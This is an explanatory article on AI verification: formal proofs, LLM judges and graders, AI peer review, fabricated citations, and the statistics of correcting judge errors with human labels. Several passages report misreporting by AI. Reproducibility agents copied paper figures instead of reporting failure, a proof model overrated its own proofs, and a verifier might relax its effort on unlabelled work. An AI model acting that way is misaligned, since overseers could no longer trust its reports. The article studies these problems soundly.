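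Anthropic's Lean proof covers its paper's main theorem, but according to its documentation, "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." The company kept the statement file short so that people could compare it with the paper, but used AI models to make its own comparison. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, then read both companies' formal statements by hand, without comparing them with the papers. This reading matters more for the hypothesis itself, because if the proved statement contradicts the hypothesis, the hypothesis is false even if the paper misdescribes the theorem.

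Even a short statement about running time depends on definitions of a computer, a step and the way the problem is written down. If the definition of a step allowed unlimited work, a fast algorithm would be easy to find but would prove nothing about the hypothesis. The blog Computational Complexity (June 2026) called the field "very messy to formulate technically" and complained that no AI would supply a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about running times.

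Both Lean proofs used a theoretical model of a computer, whereas the papers stated their running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported in November that he had closed this gap for both proofs, although AI agents wrote much of the connecting proof. He also noted that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem."

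Mathematicians have begun to treat a Lean check as a normal part of announcing a result. Quanta Magazine reports that a Lean check gave them confidence in OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up". According to Computational Complexity, Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same equations, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Most AI-written arguments, including most mathematics written in ordinary language, are not checked this way.

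### Why software is harder to specify

The Exponential Time Hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and experts had agreed on its meaning for 27 years. A booking program has no such short, agreed specification. A full one would have to cover late arrivals, cancellations, discounts, taxes and refunds, and some of these rules may be known only to the manager. A proof that the program counts nights correctly would not show that it refunds the right amount.

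A specification can also be so weak that a useless program satisfies it. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement on every input, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

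A model that writes the specification after reading the code can repeat the hotel's mistake in a more convincing form. It might specify that `nights` returns the number of hours divided by 24, rounded up. The function does this for every input, so the proof would be correct and complete, but the hotel would still charge autumn guests for three nights.

So the quality of a proof about software depends on how faithfully a model or a person translates an informal request into a formal specification. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates this translation from the search for a proof, and notes that a proof assistant cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. The studies of tests give some idea of how well models translate, because each expected output specifies a small part of what the software should do.

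Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recover the intended behaviour from buggy code. A model read each faulty function and wrote a short description of what the function should do. It then wrote tests from different combinations of the code and the description. In every case it could also see the function's name and the surrounding code.

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Tests that exposed the bug | Functions with an exposed bug (of 318) |
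|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |

The models exposed bugs in more functions when they could not see the faulty code. The description helped further, but only if it replaced the code. Even then, the models exposed the bug in fewer than a quarter of the functions, and some descriptions repeated the bug from the code.

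A request in a person's own words, even a vague one, is a better starting point for tests than a description accompanied by faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with task descriptions from another study, whose researchers had deliberately made them vaguer. On average, tests written from these descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the faulty code together. The tasks were introductory exercises, where a model can often guess the missing details, but it is less likely to guess something like a hotel's refund policy.

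### Choosing checks with labelled examples

If nobody can write a full specification, people can still label some outputs as right or wrong and look for checks that agree with the labels. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this search. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, and each function tests for one property of an output. The system compares their verdicts with the labels. In a second call, the model examines the wrong verdicts and suggests why they happened, and in a third it revises the functions. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set of one to six functions that agrees best with the labels.

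The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for checks that GPT-5.4 wrote. A score falls when a check accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones. GPT-4.1 produced the outputs that guided the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced those used for the last column.

| Task | First attempt | After the search | After the search, on the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
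| Programming | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Multi-step use of software tools | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following detailed instructions | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The middle column is optimistic, because the system appears to have been scored on the same labelled outputs that guided its search. In the last column, which is a fairer test, the checks held up well on mathematics and programming but not on the use of software tools. On tool use, the first attempts by four of the five models tested scored exactly 49.7 with the other model's outputs, which suggests that their checks gave every output the same verdict.

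The first attempts show how poor a model's checks can be before anything outside the model corrects them. Labels from the benchmarks' own graders improved the checks, but the selected checks can repeat the graders' mistakes. If a team labelled Django patches with SWE-bench's original tests, the search would favour checks that accept the 25 patches with the password bug.

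## How well do models check arguments, facts and research?

A written argument can't be run like code, so checking one means reading it and comparing it with something else. Proofs are checked against the judgement of mathematicians, who usually agree on whether a step is valid once someone has pointed to it. Anyone can look up a cited source, although readers may disagree about what it supports. A research paper may contain definite errors, but reviewers also judge whether the work is new and important, and they have no outside record that would settle those questions.

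### Training a verifier on experts' grades

Models learning mathematics are usually rewarded for matching a known final answer. This doesn't work for proofs that have no such answer, and it also encourages correct answers that come from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek instead trained a model to judge the reasoning in proofs written in ordinary language.

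The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier read each proof without a reference solution, listed its faults and graded it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's, so giving 0.5 to a proof the expert had graded 0 earned a reward of 0.5.

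This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while reporting faults that weren't there. Experts therefore also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Adding its score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. But the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so the result is weaker evidence than new expert grades would be.

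The researchers then used the verifier's grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. When this model assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the model correctly describes it as worthless, but earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect.

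As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and expert grading took longer. The researchers replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the same lowest grade, that grade becomes its label. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

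This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The procedure fails when every analysis misses an error. The proof then gets a label of 1, and training teaches the verifier to accept that kind of error.

Experts' grades were the original standard for both the verifier and the meta-verifier. Experts also graded the final proofs, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times and revised the best until one passed all 64 analyses or it had done 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems all passed all 64 analyses, and the model usually identified real faults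 in its other attempts. Unanimous approval was therefore informative on these problems, but Shao and colleagues tested only 24 problems from three competitions, too few to estimate how often the model accepts a flawed proof.

### Agreement with expert graders

Other studies compare models' marks with experts'. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 United States olympiad. Two experts marked the 48 solutions from 0 to 7. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. All 14 models' agreement with the experts was below 0.70 when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and no higher than 0.53 when they had only the problem and the solution to be marked.

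These figures don't measure how many wrong proofs a model would accept. The scale weights each disagreement by its square, so a one-point difference counts 1/49 as much as a seven-point one. A grader that gives 7 to every proof deserving 6 would lose little agreement, but if only a 7 counts as valid, it would have accepted all of those faulty proofs.

Whether a model marks too high or too low is a better clue to whether it accepts faulty proofs. With a reference solution and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 marked 2.2 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 points too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.6 points too low. The three models that marked too high would probably accept many faulty proofs, but we can't tell how many from an average.

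Models may sometimes be too harsh rather than too generous. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations mark an undergraduate exam. Every model family made smaller errors when told to give partial credit liberally than when told to demand complete justification, which suggests the strict instructions made them too harsh. Sapkota and Murshed recommend using models as assistants whose marks a teacher can audit.

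A model judge and human experts can also disagree about individual answers when their totals nearly match. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory (the mathematics of networks), a model judge marked 82% of GPT-5's graduate-level answers correct, and human experts marked 81% correct. But the judge's agreement with individual experts was only 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. On one topic, the experts faulted answers for invented statements, while the judge faulted the same answers for using a wrong method. The judge's explanation would have led a student to fix the wrong thing.

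### Does it sound true, or does the source say so?

Asking a model whether a statement sounds true tests only what the model learned in training. The model can accept outdated facts, as in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, or reject true statements that are newer than its training. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues list mistakes about dates and outdated knowledge among the problems that authors reported most often, and say they have since fixed these by improving the tool's web search.

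Part of checking a claim against a source doesn't require a model. Suppose a consultant's report states that text-message reminders cut missed hospital appointments by 30%, and cites a journal article. A program can check whether the article exists and whether its title, authors and year match the citation. A person or a model then has to read the article to see whether it supports the claim, since it may report a 30% cut at one clinic and no change at eleven others.

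Several official reports would have failed checks that a program can run. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI-generated errors. According to Fahn and Li, in a commentary on AI in organisations, these included citations to nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. A search for each title would have exposed the missing papers, even if the report's broad conclusions were defensible. Catching the misattributed quotation would have required opening the source and looking for the words.

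A month later, Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. Looking up only the researchers would have made these citations seem more credible, so a checker has to look up the studies themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reported that Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte in October 2026 for a report that contained fake references and wrong sums. A checker has to redo the calculations to find the wrong sums, because a search would not reveal them.

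Some false citations lead to a real article, but not the one they name. *The Guardian* found six faulty citations in a report on age-checking technology that Australia's communications minister had published in support of a ban on social media for children under 16. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) reports that some of the permanent identifiers in these citations led to no article and others led to the wrong one. The organisation that wrote the report said it had used AI only to edit text. It also said it had always checked that its references were genuine, a claim anyone can test by following the links.

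A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. In 2025, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues reported that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made in answer to medical questions were not supported by the sources it cited, even with web search. They used a model to compare each statement with its source, and its verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and the models are now old. Checking a claim against a source should be easier than judging it from memory, because the verifier has the evidence.

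### AI reviews at scientific conferences

Large AI conferences have tested models in several parts of peer review. At ICLR 2025, a model checked reviews rather than papers, looking for vague comments, possible misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone, and privately sent suggestions to the reviewers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 20,000 of these reviews. It found that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and that evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found the new versions more informative.

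The AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review a clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews were rated 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2, but respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and focused too much on minor issues.

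Among reviewers and senior members, 47% said the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, and an author may be impressed by a criticism that is wrong.

Google's tool gave feedback only to authors, before they submitted papers to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). In a survey, 12% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. This is better evidence than a general rating because the authors had to find and repair the fault. But only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and authors who found it useful may have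 been more likely to respond.

ICML also ran a randomised trial of its rules for reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted about 27% of papers under each policy, and average scores were almost identical. Neither policy allowed AI reviewing, so these results don't show that it has no effect. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use.

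### Planted errors and real ones

None of these trials had a list of the errors in each paper, so they can't show what share the AI reviews missed. Researchers can create such a list by planting errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 did best of five models, identifying 39.1% of 713 planted errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on a separate set of 783 planted errors. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model.

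More recent models have done somewhat better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best combination was GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. This combination caught 71.6% of the errors, including 85% of flaws in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign.

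For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, which again used GPT-5.5, caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which he had made by deleting something. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked. Nothing left in the paper is wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should be there and ask for the missing information.

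Different models caught different errors, so combining their findings raised the share caught, to 83.3% with six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test and to 93% with all the systems in Litvak's. These gains are much larger than the few points Yang and colleagues found for code review. But the combined findings include anything that any one model flagged, so the false alarms add up too.

Neither experiment measured those false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about problems that hadn't been planted were right. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Someone who runs it ten times must sift through about 100 issues to find one that matters. On a public version of OpenAIReview, users disliked 283 of the 690 comments they voted on,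 and a model judge attributed 109 of those dislikes to false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so the false-alarm rate across all comments could be quite different.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones scientists make. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to write their errors, which could favour mistakes that models notice easily, and only 33 of the 40 they inspected were definitely errors. Jayaram and colleagues used 29 real errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that had been corrected or retracted. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them, while Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 90%. The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones and searches the web to remove false criticisms before merging the results.

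In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that disproved the main theorem. A mathematician can check a counterexample without trusting the tool. The 90% figure needs more caution because the corrections and retractions were already public, so the model may have learned about some of them in training, and the tool could search the web. The test also contained no sound papers, so it doesn't measure how often the tool would wrongly reject one.

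### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

AI-assisted reviews do not seem to favour AI-assisted papers over human-written papers of similar quality. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using typical vocabulary to detect AI assistance. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The gap between these two figures disappeared once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by a model were worse still, because they gave good and bad papers similar scores.

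*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a less reassuring result when it compared 100 human papers with papers on the same topics written entirely by AI. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the AI papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. People then compared the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the AI paper in 33%. However, they made only 30 judgements, and such extreme pairs may not be representative.

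Style explains at least part of the preference. When a model rewrote 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

A much more serious fault was that the AI papers reported experiments that never took place. To save money, Li and colleagues had the AI predict the results instead. The three reviewers still gave between 56% and 71% of these papers a score high enough for acceptance. If a paper counts as correct only when its experiments took place, these percentages are also the false acceptance rates. The reviewers could hardly have known without asking for the code and running it, because the researchers had kept the invented improvements no larger than those in the matching human papers.

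### What tools, sources and labels add

Reviewers with access to tools do better, though often not only because of the tools. The AAAI system checked each paper in five stages, some of which could run code or search the web. Biswas and colleagues measured how many planted errors each stage caught in its own area.

| Kind of error | Tool | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
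| Framing of the problem | None | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | None | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | Running code | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | Running code | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | Web search | 26% | 53% | 45% |

A dedicated stage helped most in an area where the model had no tools and least in technical correctness, where it could run code. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from looking for one kind of problem at a time. OpenAIReview's passage-by-passage reading similarly raised the share of errors GPT-5.5 caught from 60% to 72%. The system in the last row of the table found some errors but left them out of its final review, much as code reviewers sometimes identify a defect and still approve the patch.

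Giving a model a source to check against helps only if the model can use it. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, a reference solution and marking scheme improved agreement with the experts by 0.06 on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with them. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented things. Training on solutions with known marks also helped much more when the model had the reference and marking scheme. It raised the agreement score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 0.02 to 0.35 with them, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them.

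A model can also misuse a source. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reviews attempts to have AI agents rerun the analyses behind published papers. At the MLSys conference in 2026, authors repaired or clarified problems that an agent had found. In a test on social science research, giving agents the paper slightly improved their overall accuracy. But when a result could not be reproduced because materials were missing, the agents sometimes copied the number from the paper. This looks like a perfect reproduction unless someone checks what the agent ran.

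## How much outside checking is still needed?

People need to know how often a verifier is wrong to decide how far to rely on it, and they can't work that out from its verdicts alone. Suppose a judge accepts 780 of 1,000 patches. If it never makes a mistake, 780 patches are correct. If it accepts 30% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones, like the judge in the earlier example, 800 are correct. If it accepts 78% of patches at random, anywhere from none to all 1,000 could be correct.

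A second model could grade the first one's verdicts, but then someone needs to know how often the second model is wrong, and a third would have the same problem. This *regress of verifiers* stops only when somebody compares verdicts with ground truth. The regress is easy to overlook in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested model judges on 54 directories of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement the paper reports is agreement with another model. The paper acknowledges this weakness.

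### What agreement can reveal

Adding more models to a panel does not by itself remove the need for outside checking. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if nothing is known about the models' errors, any pattern of verdicts is consistent with any share of correct items, from 0% to 100%. This is because the models might respond to correct and wrong items in the same way, in which case their verdicts carry no information about which items are correct. Assuming that correct items get at least as many approvals as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two might still get equally many.

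Evidence from outside the models narrows the range. Let *v* be the share of items that a judge accepts. Suppose tests on items with known answers show that it accepts at least a share *a* of correct items and rejects at least a share *b* of wrong ones. Then the true share of correct items, θ, must satisfy

(*v* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *v*/*a*.

If the judge accepts at least 90% of correct patches and rejects at least 70% of wrong ones, its 780 acceptances mean that between 69% and 87% of the patches are correct. If those rates are exactly 90% and 70%, then 80% of the patches are correct.

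Without outside evidence, we have to assume something about how the errors are related, such as the independence that Weaver relies on. But model judges' errors are correlated, and Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Repeated verdicts from a single model are even less independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small open models judge 250 answers ten times each, with three prompts. A standard statistical method then estimated each model's false acceptance rate from the spread of its verdicts, with a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the range missed the rate calculated from human labels, and the method underestimated the model's total error. The method treated ten repetitions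 of a mistake as ten independent judgments, so it mistook consistent errors for certainty.

Zhang and Martinez improved the method by also estimating how strongly the repeated verdicts are correlated. On the easier of the two question sets, the ranges then contained the true value 90% of the time. But the improved method still has to assume that the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which can't be confirmed from the verdicts. If the model does the opposite, the method would treat the wrong answers as the right ones.

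Correcting a known bias runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a judge that compares pairs of answers usually picks the longer one. The longer answers may be better, or the judge may favour length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't separate these explanations. If you add a point to the quality of every long answer and subtract a point from the judge's bias towards long answers, every predicted verdict stays the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about how much of the preference was bias, even after 26 times as many comparisons were collected.

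Information that the researchers supplied did help. With ten or more answers of known quality, they could test whether a correction for length improved the ranking. They could also show the judge short and long versions of the same content, so that any preference had to come from the presentation. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version every time, but the strongest judges showed no such bias.

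### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

A modest number of labels can correct a very large number of verdicts. Statisticians call the method *prediction-powered inference*. Count an acceptance or a correct item as 1, and a rejection or a wrong item as 0. The estimate of how often the system is right is then

(mean verdict on unlabelled items) + (mean of truth minus verdict on labelled items).

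Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 100,000 unlabelled patches. An engineer then determines whether each of 400 other patches, drawn at random from the same source, is correct, and finds that the judge wrongly rejected 32 and wrongly accepted 24. The judge's acceptance rate on those 400 was therefore too low by (32 − 24)/400, or 2 percentage points. Adding this to 78% gives an estimate that 80% of patches are correct. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this estimate is right on average for any number of labelled and unlabelled items, without any assumption about the judge's two error rates.

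The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. A *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. Without a judge, this error comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. If a system is right 80% of the time, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 labels.

When a judge has scored plenty of unlabelled items, almost all the uncertainty comes from the corrections. Each correction is 0 when the judge is right and +1 or −1 when it is wrong. If the judge wrongly accepts items as often as it wrongly rejects them, the variance of the corrections equals the share of items it gets wrong. A judge that is wrong on 15% of items therefore reduces the number of labels needed only from 1,600 to 1,500, while one that is wrong on 4% reduces it to 400.

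A judge that is wrong on 20% of items would raise the number of labels needed to 2,000, because correcting its mistakes takes more labels than ignoring it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a version of the method that avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate less with the truth. With the best weight, the number of labels falls to 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the judge, where ρ is that correlation.

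| Share of items the judge gets wrong | Labels needed, judge at full weight | Labels needed, judge at best weight |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,375 |
| 15% | 1,500 | about 1,150 |
| 4% | 400 | 375 |

The number of labels a team needs does not grow with the amount of work. If the labelled patches are chosen at random from the full set, a team needs about the same number for ten million patches as for a hundred thousand. This is the best argument that people can keep up with AI output without reading all of it.

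But the result is an average, so it doesn't identify which patches are wrong. Zhang and Martinez found that when a judge barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, adding labels improved the estimate of the overall rate but not the sorting of individual answers. Measuring rare faults also takes many more labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted patch in a thousand is wrong, a team would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen accepted patches and find none wrong.

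### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades cannot cut the number of labels by more than half, however many verdicts it gives. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the judge also makes 20 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Even this judge reduces the 1,600 labels only to 1,000. The saving approaches one half only when the system is nearly perfect.

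The theorem applies when people label a random sample of items, the estimate is right on average, the truth and the verdict are both yes-or-no, and the judge is right at least half the time. If the judge gives a probability instead, the limit applies to prediction-powered inference but not necessarily to every other method.

The most important condition for this limit is that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers. This is likely when judging is about as hard as doing the task, as with a new model that is better than any available judge. Where checking is easier, the limit allows a larger reduction in labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. In the table, the judge that is wrong on 4% of items reduces it by more than three quarters because it makes only a fifth as many mistakes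 as the system.

In tests on multiple-choice questions, using an AI judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. Sampling easy and hard items separately can help somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues found that a judge still rarely cut the labels needed by more than half.

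An AI judge can often agree with experts without reducing the number of expert labels needed. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves 95% of its answers at random will agree with the truth on 90.5% of them. The judge's approval rate exactly matches the system's accuracy, but confirming this takes as many labels as measuring the accuracy directly.

Choosing between ways of checking requires fewer labels, because it only requires ranking them. Iyengar used a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, to decide how to divide a computing budget between generating candidate answers and checking them. On new tasks, his plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. An error that affects all the options equally doesn't change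 their ranking, but it would distort an estimate of how many answers are wrong.

### Why a new generator needs new labels

Dorner and colleagues count the labels needed for each system separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction that offers another way to save labels, which is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If *v* is the share of answers the judge accepts, *t* the share of correct answers it accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, the share of correct answers is

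(*v* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

For the judge that accepted 780 patches, this is (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. The same *t* and *f* can be used for another generator if the judge's error rates stay the same. The paper's simulation assumes this. It varies how many of the labelled answers are correct but holds the judge's rates fixed at the same values as in this example.

Earlier results give good reason to doubt the assumption, because judges tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when the generator is better. Suppose a new model is also right 80% of the time, but its wrong patches are more plausible and the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge now accepts 720 correct patches and 120 wrong ones, or 84% of the 1,000 patches. With the old error rates, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60, or 90%. The team would conclude that the new model makes half as many mistakes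 as the old one, when it makes the same number.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one set of labels widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points. The correction therefore increased the error, and the range wrongly excluded Gemma's actual lead.

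The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen. It accepted Qwen's correct answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. The formula divides by this difference, *t* − *f*, so when it is small, any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect. Separate labels for each model, used with prediction-powered inference, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was ahead, but by less than this, and the 95% range, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the judge was more reliable and the two models were almost equal, the same method came within about a point of the truth, while reused labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

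Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share labels. This requires some of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid. It also means a team has to label new work whenever it replaces its generator, even if the judge stays the same.

Labels can also mislead if the verifier checks real work less carefully than the labelled sample. A reviewer that withheld effort on real patches could approve faults it would have caught in a test. A team can reduce this risk by choosing which items to label after the verifier has given its verdicts, so the verifier can't treat those items differently.

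### People as the outside standard

Most labels come from people, who also make mistakes. Suppose the engineers who label patches accept half of the wrong ones and reject none of the correct ones. A system that is right 80% of the time will then appear right 90% of the time, and more labels will only make that wrong figure more precise. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people too. If hurried or inexpert graders are less accurate than the system they grade, their opinions can replace at most half of the reliable labels.

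It is not unusual for human reviewers to miss half of the faults in code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in twelve small programs and asked 29 developers, averaging eleven years' experience, to review them. Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of the problems. Most of the problems were faults of structure or documentation, and only about a third were errors in what the program does, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers accept broken code. But the programs had at most 528 lines each and needed no specialist knowledge, which should have made them easier to review than most real code.

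To test whether AI helps, the experiment also had the developers start from a GPT-4 review for some programs. GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews again contained a median of 50%. They kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Across all the programs, reviewers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. The AI-assisted reviews listed more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

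The reviews did not get faster either. The median time was 37 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Yang and colleagues cite these results as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. They also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

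GPT-4 is now far behind the best reviewers, so the results from a third group of developers may be more useful. Tufano and colleagues gave this group a complete list of the planted problems and told them that AI had written it. The developers usually kept every item, and their median score was 100%. A person's final review therefore seems to depend heavily on the AI review it started from. Better AI reviewers should lead people to report more faults, but the people may add little checking of their own. If they look only where the AI has looked, they will miss the faults it missed, and their approval won't be an independent standard for measuring the AI.

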